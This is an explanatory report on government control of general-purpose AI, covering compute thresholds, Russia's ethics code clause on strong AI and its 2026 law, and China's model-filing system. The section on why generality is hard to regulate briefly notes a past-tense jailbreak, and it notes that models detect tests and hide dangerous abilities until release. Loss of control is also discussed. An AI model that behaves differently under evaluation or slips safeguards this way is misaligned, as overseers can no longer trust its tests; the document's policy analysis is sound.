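# State control of general-purpose AI: what national codes say, and the arguments for and against

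## What general-purpose AI is, and the forms state control can take

General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, can perform many kinds of task, whereas narrow AI does one fixed job, such as ranking search results or playing chess. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the strongest models, and governments have begun to write codes and laws for them. State control means any government power to decide who may build, release or use an AI system, and on what terms. It ranges from voluntary codes of conduct to state-owned laboratories. Russia has put the idea most bluntly in its *AI Ethics Code* (2023), whose official English text places the use of "general" AI under state control.

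Supporters of state control argue that companies have too little incentive to prevent harm. Many of the harms fall on people who neither make nor buy the product, and a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to one that does not. Opponents argue that officials who act on little evidence may lock in bad rules, and that a government that decides which models reach the public can favour its allies.

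### Five terms for different things

The broadest definition of general-purpose AI is any model or system that can perform a variety of tasks. It comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The report includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt it to many jobs in biology, even though it can't do unrelated work such as drafting a contract. The report also distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content filters and web access. A rule for models can therefore miss dangers that come from the tools a developer attaches to them.

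Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a far smaller class than general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues treat it as hypothetical and define it as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In 2025, leading systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture, so by this definition they were general-purpose AI but not AGI. Others use less demanding definitions, so a claim that AGI has arrived means little unless the speaker defines the term.

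Russian officials write of "universal" or "strong" AI. The country's 2019 strategy, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), describes strong AI as able, like a person, to solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. Weak AI solves only highly specialised problems, and the strategy includes the machine-learning products of 2019 in this class. A chatbot fits neither description well. In February 2024 a presidential decree added separate definitions of "large generative models" and "strong artificial intelligence", according to DataGuidance's legal news item *Russia*. The separate entries suggest that officials do not regard the two as the same thing. The English version of the ethics code obscures this distinction because it has "general" where the Russian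 text, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, has "strong", and an English reader could easily suppose that the clause covers ChatGPT.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. An unchanged model can drop out of this class as newer ones surpass it. GPT-5 was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in 2025, but had fallen behind by the summer of 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6. If a law refers to frontier models without giving a date or a numerical threshold, someone has to keep deciding which models it covers.

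Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. A program that only sped up the training code of other models would be narrow AI, but it would still contribute to this process. An image generator, which Bengio and colleagues count as general-purpose, would contribute little or nothing.

### Why generality is hard to regulate

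The manufacturer of an infusion pump states its intended use, the regulator checks the pump against that use, and a hospital that uses it for something else does so outside the approval. Clause 4.1 of Russia's code sets a similar rule for AI, requiring developers and users to keep a system to its intended purpose and prescribed subject area. The maker of a tumour-detection program can comply with that. But a general-purpose model that reviews software, drafts speeches and explains tax law has no prescribed subject area, and any list of its permitted uses would either be far from complete or permit nearly everything.

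Legislators could test the model itself instead of listing uses. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why this may work less well than hoped. Testers cannot try every phrasing, and researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models can also behave badly and still score well on benchmarks. In one study, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A bigger problem for government testers is that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability may not show up until after release.

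Governments face further problems. Developers keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data, what went wrong in training and how the model did on internal tests. One model may also be used in products across health care, finance and education, so no single regulator oversees all its uses and one fault can affect every product at once. Capabilities also improve from month to month, while a major law takes years. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because rules made early may prove useless or harmful, but waiting may leave people exposed.

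### Three classes of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Misuse means deliberately using the system to do harm, through fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or weapons development. The evidence is fairly solid for some harms. For example, criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker but more worrying. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

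Malfunctions are unintended failures. They include invented facts, faulty code and, in the most extreme case, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

Systemic risks, in their usage, come from widespread deployment across society and include disruption of the labour market and the loss of people's capacity to think and choose for themselves. Early studies found no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing. In European Union law, "systemic risk" instead means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, and can include a cyberattack or a loss of control.

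The classes call for different kinds of control. A government can reduce misuse by limiting who gets access, and it may catch some malfunctions by testing. Neither does much about a change in the labour market, because testing a single model before release will not show what happens when half the firms in an industry adopt it.

### Compute thresholds

Legislators who cannot list a model's uses have instead based rules on something they can measure, usually the computation used in training. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetical step such as an addition or a multiplication. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives the advantages of this measure. A model's error falls predictably as training computation rises, so computation is a reasonable stand-in for capability. Governments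 can also measure it, detect it and deny it to others, since few companies make the chips.

A standard approximation gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model that switches on only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count.

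Take two models, both trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 400 billion parameters: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations, so the 400-billion-parameter model is above it and the 70-billion-parameter model is below. Neither reaches the 10^26 threshold in a since-revoked US executive order that required developers to report large training runs. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text crosses the European threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if trained on roughly 24 trillion tokens.

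This measure leaves out computation done after training. Developers now get much of their improvement by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, called inference scaling. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. If the operator has the model make 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and keeps the best, that takes 10,000 times as much computation and may yield a much better answer, but the figure counted towards the threshold is still 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European, American and British schemes and found that none attaches any duty to computation at the time of use. It suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length.

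How far this goes in practice is less certain. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes the effect as a threat to the whole approach, but adds that many techniques reach a plateau, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to use most of it. Getting past a plateau takes substantial work by skilled researchers, which limits who can do it.

Developers can stay below a compute threshold in other ways. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The small model's training total leaves out the computation used to train the stronger model. A developer may also build on parts of existing models, or spread training over many sites, which makes a large run harder to detect.

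The proposed fixes have drawbacks. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests two thresholds, one at 10^26 FLOP for any model and a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long computation in use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers having cloud companies count all computation, in both development and use. This would be more intrusive, because the companies would have to learn something about what their customers were computing. Ansari concludes that a threshold is a useful first screen but cannot be the whole regime. That seems right, because a threshold gives a government an easy way to identify which developers to look at but is a poor measure of what their models can do.

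### Forms of control, from weakest to strongest

Once a government has decided which systems concern it, it has a long range of instruments to choose from.

| Form | What the government can do | Stage it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Invite developers to follow written rules | Any |
| Reporting | Require developers to disclose training runs, test results or accidents | Development, use |
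| Registration | Require developers to enter a model in an official register | Release |
| Pre-release review | Test a model before others can have it, with or without power to block it | Release |
| Licensing | Forbid training or release without permission | Development, release |
| Emergency order | Restrict or shut down a model that already exists | Release, use |
| Compelled supply | Make a company provide its model to the state on the state's terms | Use |
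| Part ownership | Hold shares in a developer, perhaps with votes or board seats | All, as far as the votes reach |
| Full ownership | Make the developer's decisions as its owner | All |
| State-run project | Build the models itself | All |

Russia's *AI Ethics Code* is an example of the weakest form of control. Its website describes it as nonbinding and open to anyone who chooses to join. The stronger forms can be ranked only roughly. A government with a small, non-voting stake has less say over a release than one that issues licences. An emergency order affects one model while licensing affects every developer, but the order can take away a product that people already depend on.

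Weak instruments can also combine into stronger control. In June 2026 the US administration ordered a voluntary framework for frontier models, applied export controls that took two of Anthropic's models away from the public, and asked OpenAI to start GPT-5.6 with a limited preview. The executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps still amount to licensing, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its models will treat a request as an instruction. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, and its account of OpenAI's motives is an inference. But OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the launch at the government's request, so the government obtained a limited launch without a licensing law.

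The table's last column matters as much as the ranking. Development is building and training a model, release is making it available to others, and use is everything people then do with it. A rule on release does not apply to a model that a company keeps for itself, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. Recursive self-improvement would take place inside the developer, possibly long before any release. A government that wanted to control it would need some power over development.

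Control of use depends on someone being able to block a user's access to the model. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can cut off a customer, and a government can order it to. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. An emergency order issued after the release can therefore do little more than stop further downloads from sites within the government's reach.

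### Five questions for any code

Codes and laws on AI differ so much in length and tone that they are hard to compare clause by clause. The answers to five questions show what each would change in practice.

1. Which systems does it cover? A code about AGI may apply to nothing that exists, while a threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to models already on sale.
2. Who looks for the risks? It may be the developer, a government agency, an outside evaluator or several developers together. The developer knows most about the model and also has the most to lose from an unwelcome finding.
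3. Whom must they tell? A finding can stay inside the company, go to an official in confidence, or reach the public.
4. What may the state do about it? The answer is one or more rows of the table, together with the stage at which the power applies. Some governments can demand a report and then have no authority to act on what is in it.
5. What follows a breach? Possible answers include a fine, removal from the market, the loss of government contracts, embarrassment, and nothing at all.

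## Russia's AI ethics code and its clause on universal AI

The AI Alliance Russia, an association of technology companies, wrote the country's AI ethics code with government bodies in 2021. The code was discussed at the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, and at the Civic Chamber, an official consultative body, before the first companies signed it. Most of *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, the Russian original, deals with familiar matters such as discrimination, personal data and telling people when they are talking to a machine. But clause 2.9 concerns a kind of AI that did not exist when the code was written, and places its use under state control.

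### Joining the code

An organisation joins the code by applying to the commission that runs it. The commission considers the application and keeps a public register of members. The new member appoints an AI ethics officer, preferably at once, and within two months at the latest. The officer puts the code into practice inside the organisation and is its contact for ethical questions. Members may also set up internal ethics commissions for disputed cases.

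The AI Alliance provides the central commission's secretariat. According to the *AI Ethics Code* website, Andrey Neznamov chairs the commission. He is a managing director at Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that builds the GigaChat models. Other members come from Yandex, the mobile operator MTS, several universities and the government's Analytical Center. Anyone can send the commission a question or report an unethical use of AI, and the commission publishes its answers to the most important ones.

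The code had about 30 members soon after its launch and a little over 400 by the summer of 2024. A mass signing at the International Technology Congress then added 423, roughly doubling the total. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) put the figure at over 900, including federal and regional government bodies and more than 50 international companies. By April 2026 the count on the website was 1,294. Since 423 organisations could sign at a single event, joining probably requires little of them, so the total is weak evidence of how members behave.

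The code has no fines and no procedure for expelling a member. One of the commission's working groups is responsible for assessing whether members comply, but the code attaches no consequence to a bad assessment. The only material incentive is that joining and following the code "may be taken into account" in decisions about support measures. This could matter a good deal to a company that depends on state grants, but the code does not specify who would consider membership or how much weight it would carry.

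### Clause 2.9 in Russian and in English

The clause, headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems", has two sentences. The first encourages "AI actors" to cooperate in finding and checking information about how universal AI systems might be created, and in preventing any threats they may pose. The second reads "Вопрос применения технологий «сильного» ИИ должен находиться под контролем государства", which literally means that the question of applying "strong" AI technologies must be under the state's control.

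The term "AI actors" covers developers, customers, data suppliers, testers, manufacturers and operators, as well as the officials who write rules for AI. The first sentence therefore applies to these officials along with everyone else, but gives regulators no separate task.

Suppose engineers at a member company notice that a model has begun to redesign its own training procedure, and that each new version does this better than the last. Clause 2.9 encourages the company to help establish how this works and to help prevent any threat. It does not specify whether the company should notify a ministry, the commission or a rival laboratory, how soon it should do so, or whether it should halt the training run in the meantime. A company that waited a year and then disclosed the matter at a conference would not clearly have breached the clause.

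The meaning of the second sentence depends on two nouns. The first is *применение*, "application" or "use". The drafters had used *создание*, "creation", a line earlier, so they could have included it here, but they put only application under state control. On the plain reading, a company may build strong AI without permission, and state control begins when someone wants to use it. A wider reading, in which "use" includes development, has slightly more support in the English text, because clause 2.4 there refers to "any use, including the design, development, testing, integration or operation" of harmful systems. But the Russian clause 2.4 has a different noun, *использование*, so the argument is weaker in the original.

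The other noun is *контроль*. It often means checking or supervision, as in the Russian legal term for official inspections of businesses, whereas "control" in English suggests command. A reporting duty, a licence or state ownership might each satisfy the Russian sentence.

The English translation also softens the clause in smaller ways. It uses "must" for the verb *должны* in the clauses on obeying the law and protecting personal data, but "should" in the clause on state control. It also uses "design" for "creation" in the first sentence, although the code elsewhere defines creation as design, construction and piloting. A signatory who read only the English could think that the clause doesn't cover information about a half-built system.

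The clause's heading mentions recursive self-improvement, which is a way of building AI, but neither sentence under it does. The drafters may have assumed that strong AI would come through self-improvement, so that monitoring for one would also catch the other. That assumption could be wrong, because a narrow program can contribute to self-improvement without being "universal", and human engineers might reach strong AI without much help from machines.

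The clause sets no threshold for when a system counts as universal, and it names no authority or procedure. On the five questions for any code, it is vague about coverage and makes everyone responsible for finding risks. It does not specify whom to tell, what the state may do or what follows a breach.

### Two versions, and the members abroad

The AI Alliance publishes an *AI Ethics Code* in English for international use. The translators did more than swap "strong" for "general".

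| Point | Russian version | International version |
|---|---|---|
| AI in clause 2.9 | Universal ("strong") | Universal ("general") |
| Source of definitions | Russian laws, strategy documents and technical standards | International legal acts and technical regulations |
| Who is an "AI actor" | People, foreigners included, who take part in AI activity in Russia or affecting people there | Anyone who takes part in an AI system's life cycle |
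| Forecasts before major decisions on AI | Take national priorities into account | No mention of national priorities |
| Aim of cooperation among developers | A national school of AI development, with Russian investors | An international school, with private investors |
| Who runs the commission | AI Alliance | A blank line |

The row on definitions matters most for clause 2.9. The Russian version takes its terms from Russian documents, so "strong" AI has at least the meaning given in the national strategy. The international version refers to international law, which has no settled definition of "general" AI. It is also unclear which state should exercise control, though presumably each signatory would look to its own.

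The blank line suggests that the drafters meant the international text as a template for other countries to fill in. Instead, foreign organisations have mostly joined at Russian events. Sixteen organisations, eight of them foreign companies, signed at a forum in October 2024 (AI Alliance, *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at AI Ethics Forum*, 2024). In 2025, 33 organisations from 22 countries, including Bangladesh, Cuba, Ethiopia, India and Kyrgyzstan, joined at the Global Digital Forum (AI Alliance, *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition*, 2025). The promoters have also presented the code to an advisory council in Uzbekistan and signed a memorandum on AI ethics with Iran.

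An international expert council attached to the code has 40 members from 23 countries, most of whom run companies or associations or teach at universities. A software firm in Ghana can promise to share what it knows about strong AI, but only the Ghanaian government can act on the second sentence of clause 2.9, which calls for state control of how strong AI is used.

### The clauses around it

Clause 5.3 comes closer to a working warning system. It encourages developers to tell one another about critical vulnerabilities so that these do not spread widely. Together, clauses 2.9 and 5.3 would have companies share what they know about how someone might build universal AI and which dangerous faults they have found in their existing systems. Clause 5.3 is also easier to comply with, because a developer who finds a way round a model's safeguards knows what has happened and which other companies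 use similar models. It still sets no deadline and does not specify who should receive the warning.

The heading over that part of the code puts the interests of AI development above those of competition. This supports the case for sharing, since a company that treats every discovery as a commercial secret won't warn others about the dangers it finds. But the heading doesn't put safety above development, so a developer could also cite it to justify pooling data and tools with a rival to build strong AI sooner.

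Clause 1.5 also protects secrecy. For critical systems, in special cases, it welcomes a risk assessment by a neutral third party or an authorised official body, provided that this doesn't harm the developer's trade secrets and intellectual property. A company's method for reaching universal AI would be about the most valuable trade secret it could own. The code doesn't specify which clause takes priority if clause 1.5 conflicts with the clause on universal AI.

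The entire code applies only to systems for exclusively civil use. It therefore doesn't cover the armed forces, where a government might be most tempted to deploy a very capable system early. Read literally, it also excludes any general-purpose model with both civil and military users, such as a hospital and an army.

### The strategy that funds strong AI

The Russian state, which is to control strong AI, also funds research towards it. Presidential decree 490 of October 2019 approved the national AI strategy to speed up the development of AI, support research and widen access to information and computing power. Strong AI is one of the strategy's research goals. The ethics code cites the strategy as part of its legal basis, so the two documents belong to one policy, under which Russia should try to build strong AI and the state should control how people apply it.

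A government can support the development of strong AI and also control its use, just as it can fund research into dangerous viruses and decide who may handle them. But the strategy is relevant to the clause's choice of *применение* (use) over *создание* (creation), because restricting the creation of strong AI would have conflicted with the strategy, while restricting its use does not.

The February 2024 amendments to the strategy also changed the code's meaning, though not its text. The Russian version takes its terms from current state documents, so the strategy's separate definitions of large generative models and strong AI carry over into clause 2.9, which makes it harder to argue that the clause covers today's chatbots. Further changes may follow. On 26 November 2026 Putin proposed updating the strategy, as Kommersant's *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ* (2026) reported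 from that year's AI Journey conference.

### What the legislation of 2026 adds

Lawmakers had a chance in 2026 to give the clause legal force. A bill published on 18 March covered AI systems from development through to use, according to the law-firm briefing *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026). A presidential council on civil legislation criticised the draft, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and parliament passed a much narrower text on 8 July. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists the provisions that were dropped, including the rules on "trusted" models and the detailed division of liability. Putin signed the law on 26 July as Federal Law 243-FZ.

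The law applies to "large foundation models". According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, such a model must learn from data, work towards goals set by people, perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the human level, serve as a basis for other software and have at least 1 billion parameters. They believe YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all qualify.

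The law's threshold of a billion parameters is low. If a developer trains a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, the standard approximation gives 6 × 10^9 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^22 FLOP, about 110 times less than the European Union's threshold. The law therefore covers even relatively small models, but its requirements for them are modest. As Pepeliaev Group points out, only developers of "sovereign" and "national" models must keep their models secure, set operating rules and maintain technical documentation.

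The core of the law is two labels, "sovereign" and "national" model. Both require a developer under Russian control, Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and official confirmation that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The developer of a sovereign model must also be able to reproduce the whole development process, while a national model may contain foreign components under an open licence. Developers of either type can receive state support, and they may train on copyrighted works without the owners' consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is openly accessible.

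The government's strongest new power is to decide where people may use only sovereign or national models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as the main example. Foreign models remain legal elsewhere, and systems running by March 2027 can keep their foreign models until September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

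The law does not appear to enact clause 2.9. The summaries by Pepeliaev Group, by Thotahewage and Tarasenko, and by Kurbanov and Mikheeva (2026), in *Russia adopted its first AI law*, mention neither the ethics code nor strong AI. A strong AI system would probably meet the definition of a large foundation model, but the law would then cover it only in the way it covers GigaChat. A Russian strong AI could qualify for subsidies, and the government could keep a foreign one out of state systems by reserving them for Russian models. This power depends on a model's nationality and values, so a dangerous ability would not by itself bring a model under it.

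Self-improvement does appear in the law, though hardly as a threat. Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) quotes a definition of artificial intelligence that includes the ability of a system to improve its own functions independently. The heading of clause 2.9 treats self-improvement as something to control, and the statute treats it as part of what makes a program AI in the first place. (The two probably have different things in mind: a program that gets more accurate with new data is a long way from one that designs its successor.)

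By its own terms, the code covers only ethical matters that legislation does not yet regulate. Each new decree on large models could therefore narrow the code's scope. If a decree has no provisions on strong AI, signatories may disagree about whether clause 2.9 still applies.

In *Закон для нейросети*, an October article for the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, Bobrov (2026) reported that the digital ministry was preparing six decrees under the law and that experts had published a separate draft on the safe use of AI. The draft would create a register of trusted systems, let people refuse to deal with an AI in some situations and require human review of important decisions. These measures mostly protect people who use AI or are subject to its decisions. Kurbanov and Mikheeva note that the law also has no specific penalties for now.

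A presidential commission on AI, formed in February 2026, is senior enough to receive warnings about strong AI and act on them, but the new law, as the lawyers summarise it, does not give it that job. The commission includes ministers and representatives of Sber and Yandex, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko became its co-chairman in November, according to Balakirev's Vesti report *Путин включил Чернышенко в состав комиссии по вопросам ИИ* (2026). Its full title, as given in the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026), suggests that promoting AI is its priority. So does the national strategy's key target, an economic effect of 11.2 trillion roubles, which Chernyshenko's office cited in Агентство «Москва»'s *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России*.

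### The case for the clause

The best argument for clause 2.9 is early warning. A developer would be the first to see signs that its system is becoming much more general or has begun to improve itself, but it might see only part of the evidence. If several developers share what they observe, they can tell a measurement error from a trend. Sharing takes little effort and obliges nobody to stop work. The argument is stronger than it was in 2021 because researchers have since measured AI speeding up AI research.

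There is also an argument for the loose wording. Valentin Malykh, who heads language-model development at MWS AI, told Bobrov that new frontier models had come out about every ten days in the previous year and now came out every week, while a bill took about half a year on average to pass the last parliament. A statute with a precise test for strong AI might be out of date the day it took effect. A general norm that people can interpret as they learn more would last longer.

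The clause's second sentence rests on the general case for state control, which is that the developer of a system that could harm outsiders has no good claim to decide alone whether to deploy it, and that a state can bind every company at once. In principle, citizens can also hold a state to account. It is less clear how far they can do so in Russia, and the clause does not provide for a court, parliament or outside auditor to check how the state uses its control.

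There is also a practical case for Russia to control use rather than creation. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) describes almost all of the country's major AI systems as based on foreign models. If an American or Chinese laboratory creates the first strong AI, Russian officials will be able to control only its use inside Russia. Denis Astafyev, a financial-technology entrepreneur, gave Bobrov a broader reason to regulate applications. The same model may write greetings cards and help a doctor read medical data, and a mistake does far more harm in the second case.

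But neither reason addresses the danger in the heading, because self-improvement would happen during development. By the time the question of use (*применение*) arises, a Russian laboratory may already have a system it cannot fully supervise.

### The criticisms, and how far the replies go

The obvious objection to the clause is that it is vague, and after five years it is about as vague as it was at the start. Defending this as flexibility works only if someone is responsible for making the norm specific. The code provides for that through guidelines and checklists, and the commission and its working groups have used the provision often. The Global Digital Forum lists guidance on digital replicas, recommender systems and autonomous transport, declarations on generative AI and general-purpose robotics, and a separate code for healthcare. None of these titles concerns universal AI, and neither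 do any of the seven working groups on the code's website, whose subjects include medicine, education, justice and journalism.

Defenders can fairly answer the objection about enforcement by saying that a voluntary code should be judged as a voluntary code. A company that expects to be punished for bad news may hide it, so companies may disclose more in a forum without penalties. This is a decent argument for the first sentence of the clause, but it doesn't support the second, which calls for state control. If nobody can enforce that control, the sentence only expresses an opinion about what the state ought to do.

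A harder problem is that several signatories are under state ownership or control. The register begins with Sber, and its first entries also include Rostelecom, Gazprom Neft, the sovereign wealth fund RDIF and the nuclear corporation Rosatom. The commission's chairman, Neznamov, works for Sberbank and wrote about AI regulation with two colleagues from the bank, Chache and Churilova, in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (2025). Much of the cooperation that the code encourages would therefore be between the state and companies it already owns or controls.

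The government can stop a project at Sberbank without a statute, because it is the controlling shareholder and can give the bank instructions. That power comes from ownership and would exist without the code, so it is hard to count as a strength of the clause. It is also weaker at a private company, and it doesn't let the public learn what the bank found or what officials told it to do.

The last criticism is that the same state both promotes strong AI and polices it. Officials who must deliver trillions of roubles in economic effect have a reason to play down a warning that would delay a national model. In 1974 the United States addressed a similar conflict by breaking up its Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and giving regulation to a separate body. Russia's AI law moves somewhat in the opposite direction. According to Firm.One, its support measures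 for developers of sovereign and national models include the chance to take part in drafting ethical rules for AI.

Developers know things that officials don't, which is a reason to include them, but no independent body takes part alongside them. The commission could partly fix this without waiting for parliament by publishing guidance that names an office outside Sberbank and the development ministries to receive warnings under clause 2.9, gives a short list of findings that members should report, and sets a deadline for reporting them.

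## China's principles on advanced AI and its registration of models

Russia's clause on universal AI names no authority and sets no procedure, whereas China has both, at least for chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, tests chatbots before launch and can hold back any it finds unsatisfactory. The tests are mainly meant to keep forbidden content out of the answers. Most of what Chinese officials and scholars have written about AGI, self-improvement and loss of control is in voluntary documents dating from 2019 onward.

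### General capability in the early principles

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which Tsinghua and Peking universities endorsed on the day of release. A clause on long-term planning encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of several kinds of AI, including "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability. Another clause encourages cooperation to "avoid malicious AI race". TechNode (2019), a site that covers Chinese technology, called the principles more substantive than the OECD's but complained that they still lacked concrete implementation steps.

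A national expert committee issued its own governance principles three weeks later. The last one requires "continuous research and foresight" about the risks of a "higher level of AI", in the English text that the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) posted. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) has "increasingly advanced AI" instead. Neither version mentions AGI, so the principle can apply without anyone deciding whether AGI has arrived. But the principle doesn't specify who should do the research or what should happen if the findings are bad.

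The same committee, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, is more definite about control in its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). In CSET's translation, people must have "the right to terminate AI system operations at any time", and AI must be "always under human control". Another English version, catalogued as the Chinese central government's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), uses "suspend" instead of "terminate" and refers to "meaningful human control", which leaves more room to argue about how much control is enough.

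Human control differs from the state control in Russia's code because a company that can switch off its own model has human control without involving an official. CSET's translators also point out that the norms contain no penalties or enforcement provisions.

### How a chatbot gets its filing number

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government agencies issued jointly in 2023, are binding on anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this category covers typical public chatbots and image generators.

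The measures themselves reveal little about what happens next. The best description comes from the pseudonymous Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. The lawyers contradicted one another on some points and agreed that the procedure kept changing. Put together with later official documents, it goes roughly like this:

1. The company files its algorithm, under a system that began with recommendation feeds in 2022. This is largely a formality.
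2. It tests its own model and sends in a self-assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial cyberspace office test accounts. Officials, or possibly contractors, question the model.
4. If they don't like the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds.
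5. The national CAC completes the filing, and the service can launch.

A business that only uses a filed model can take an easier route and register with its local cyberspace office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) requires live products to show users which model they run on and that model's number.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that lawyers have observed many firms merely registering their assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. For public chatbots the evidence favours Sheehan, since officials get access to the model before launch and can block its release. No company formally fails, though. If its model is not accepted, a company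 adjusts it and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside can calculate a rejection rate. The published totals have grown quickly:

| Date | Services with a national filing | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | no figure |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from Bit Wise and the second from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 67 a month in September and October 2026. In Beijing, which has more filings than any other city, officials offer companies one-to-one guidance and have cut the average wait to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). So the system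 probably delays most products rather than blocking them.

A provider that breaks the rules faces warnings, orders to correct the fault and, in serious cases, suspension of the service. If a service is based abroad, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it. The CAC also acts against products already in use. In July 2026 it announced that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

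### What the tests measure

A national standard in force since November 2025 shows what a company has to check. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets
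- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medical information

The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must include at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, which cover political and social content and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14 risks. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them on the first two groups, and the company can choose how to distribute the rest. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's output before any filtering, so users should see fewer bad answers than the testers do.

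The standard also tests for excessive caution. The company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a chatbot that refuses every political question would do badly on it.

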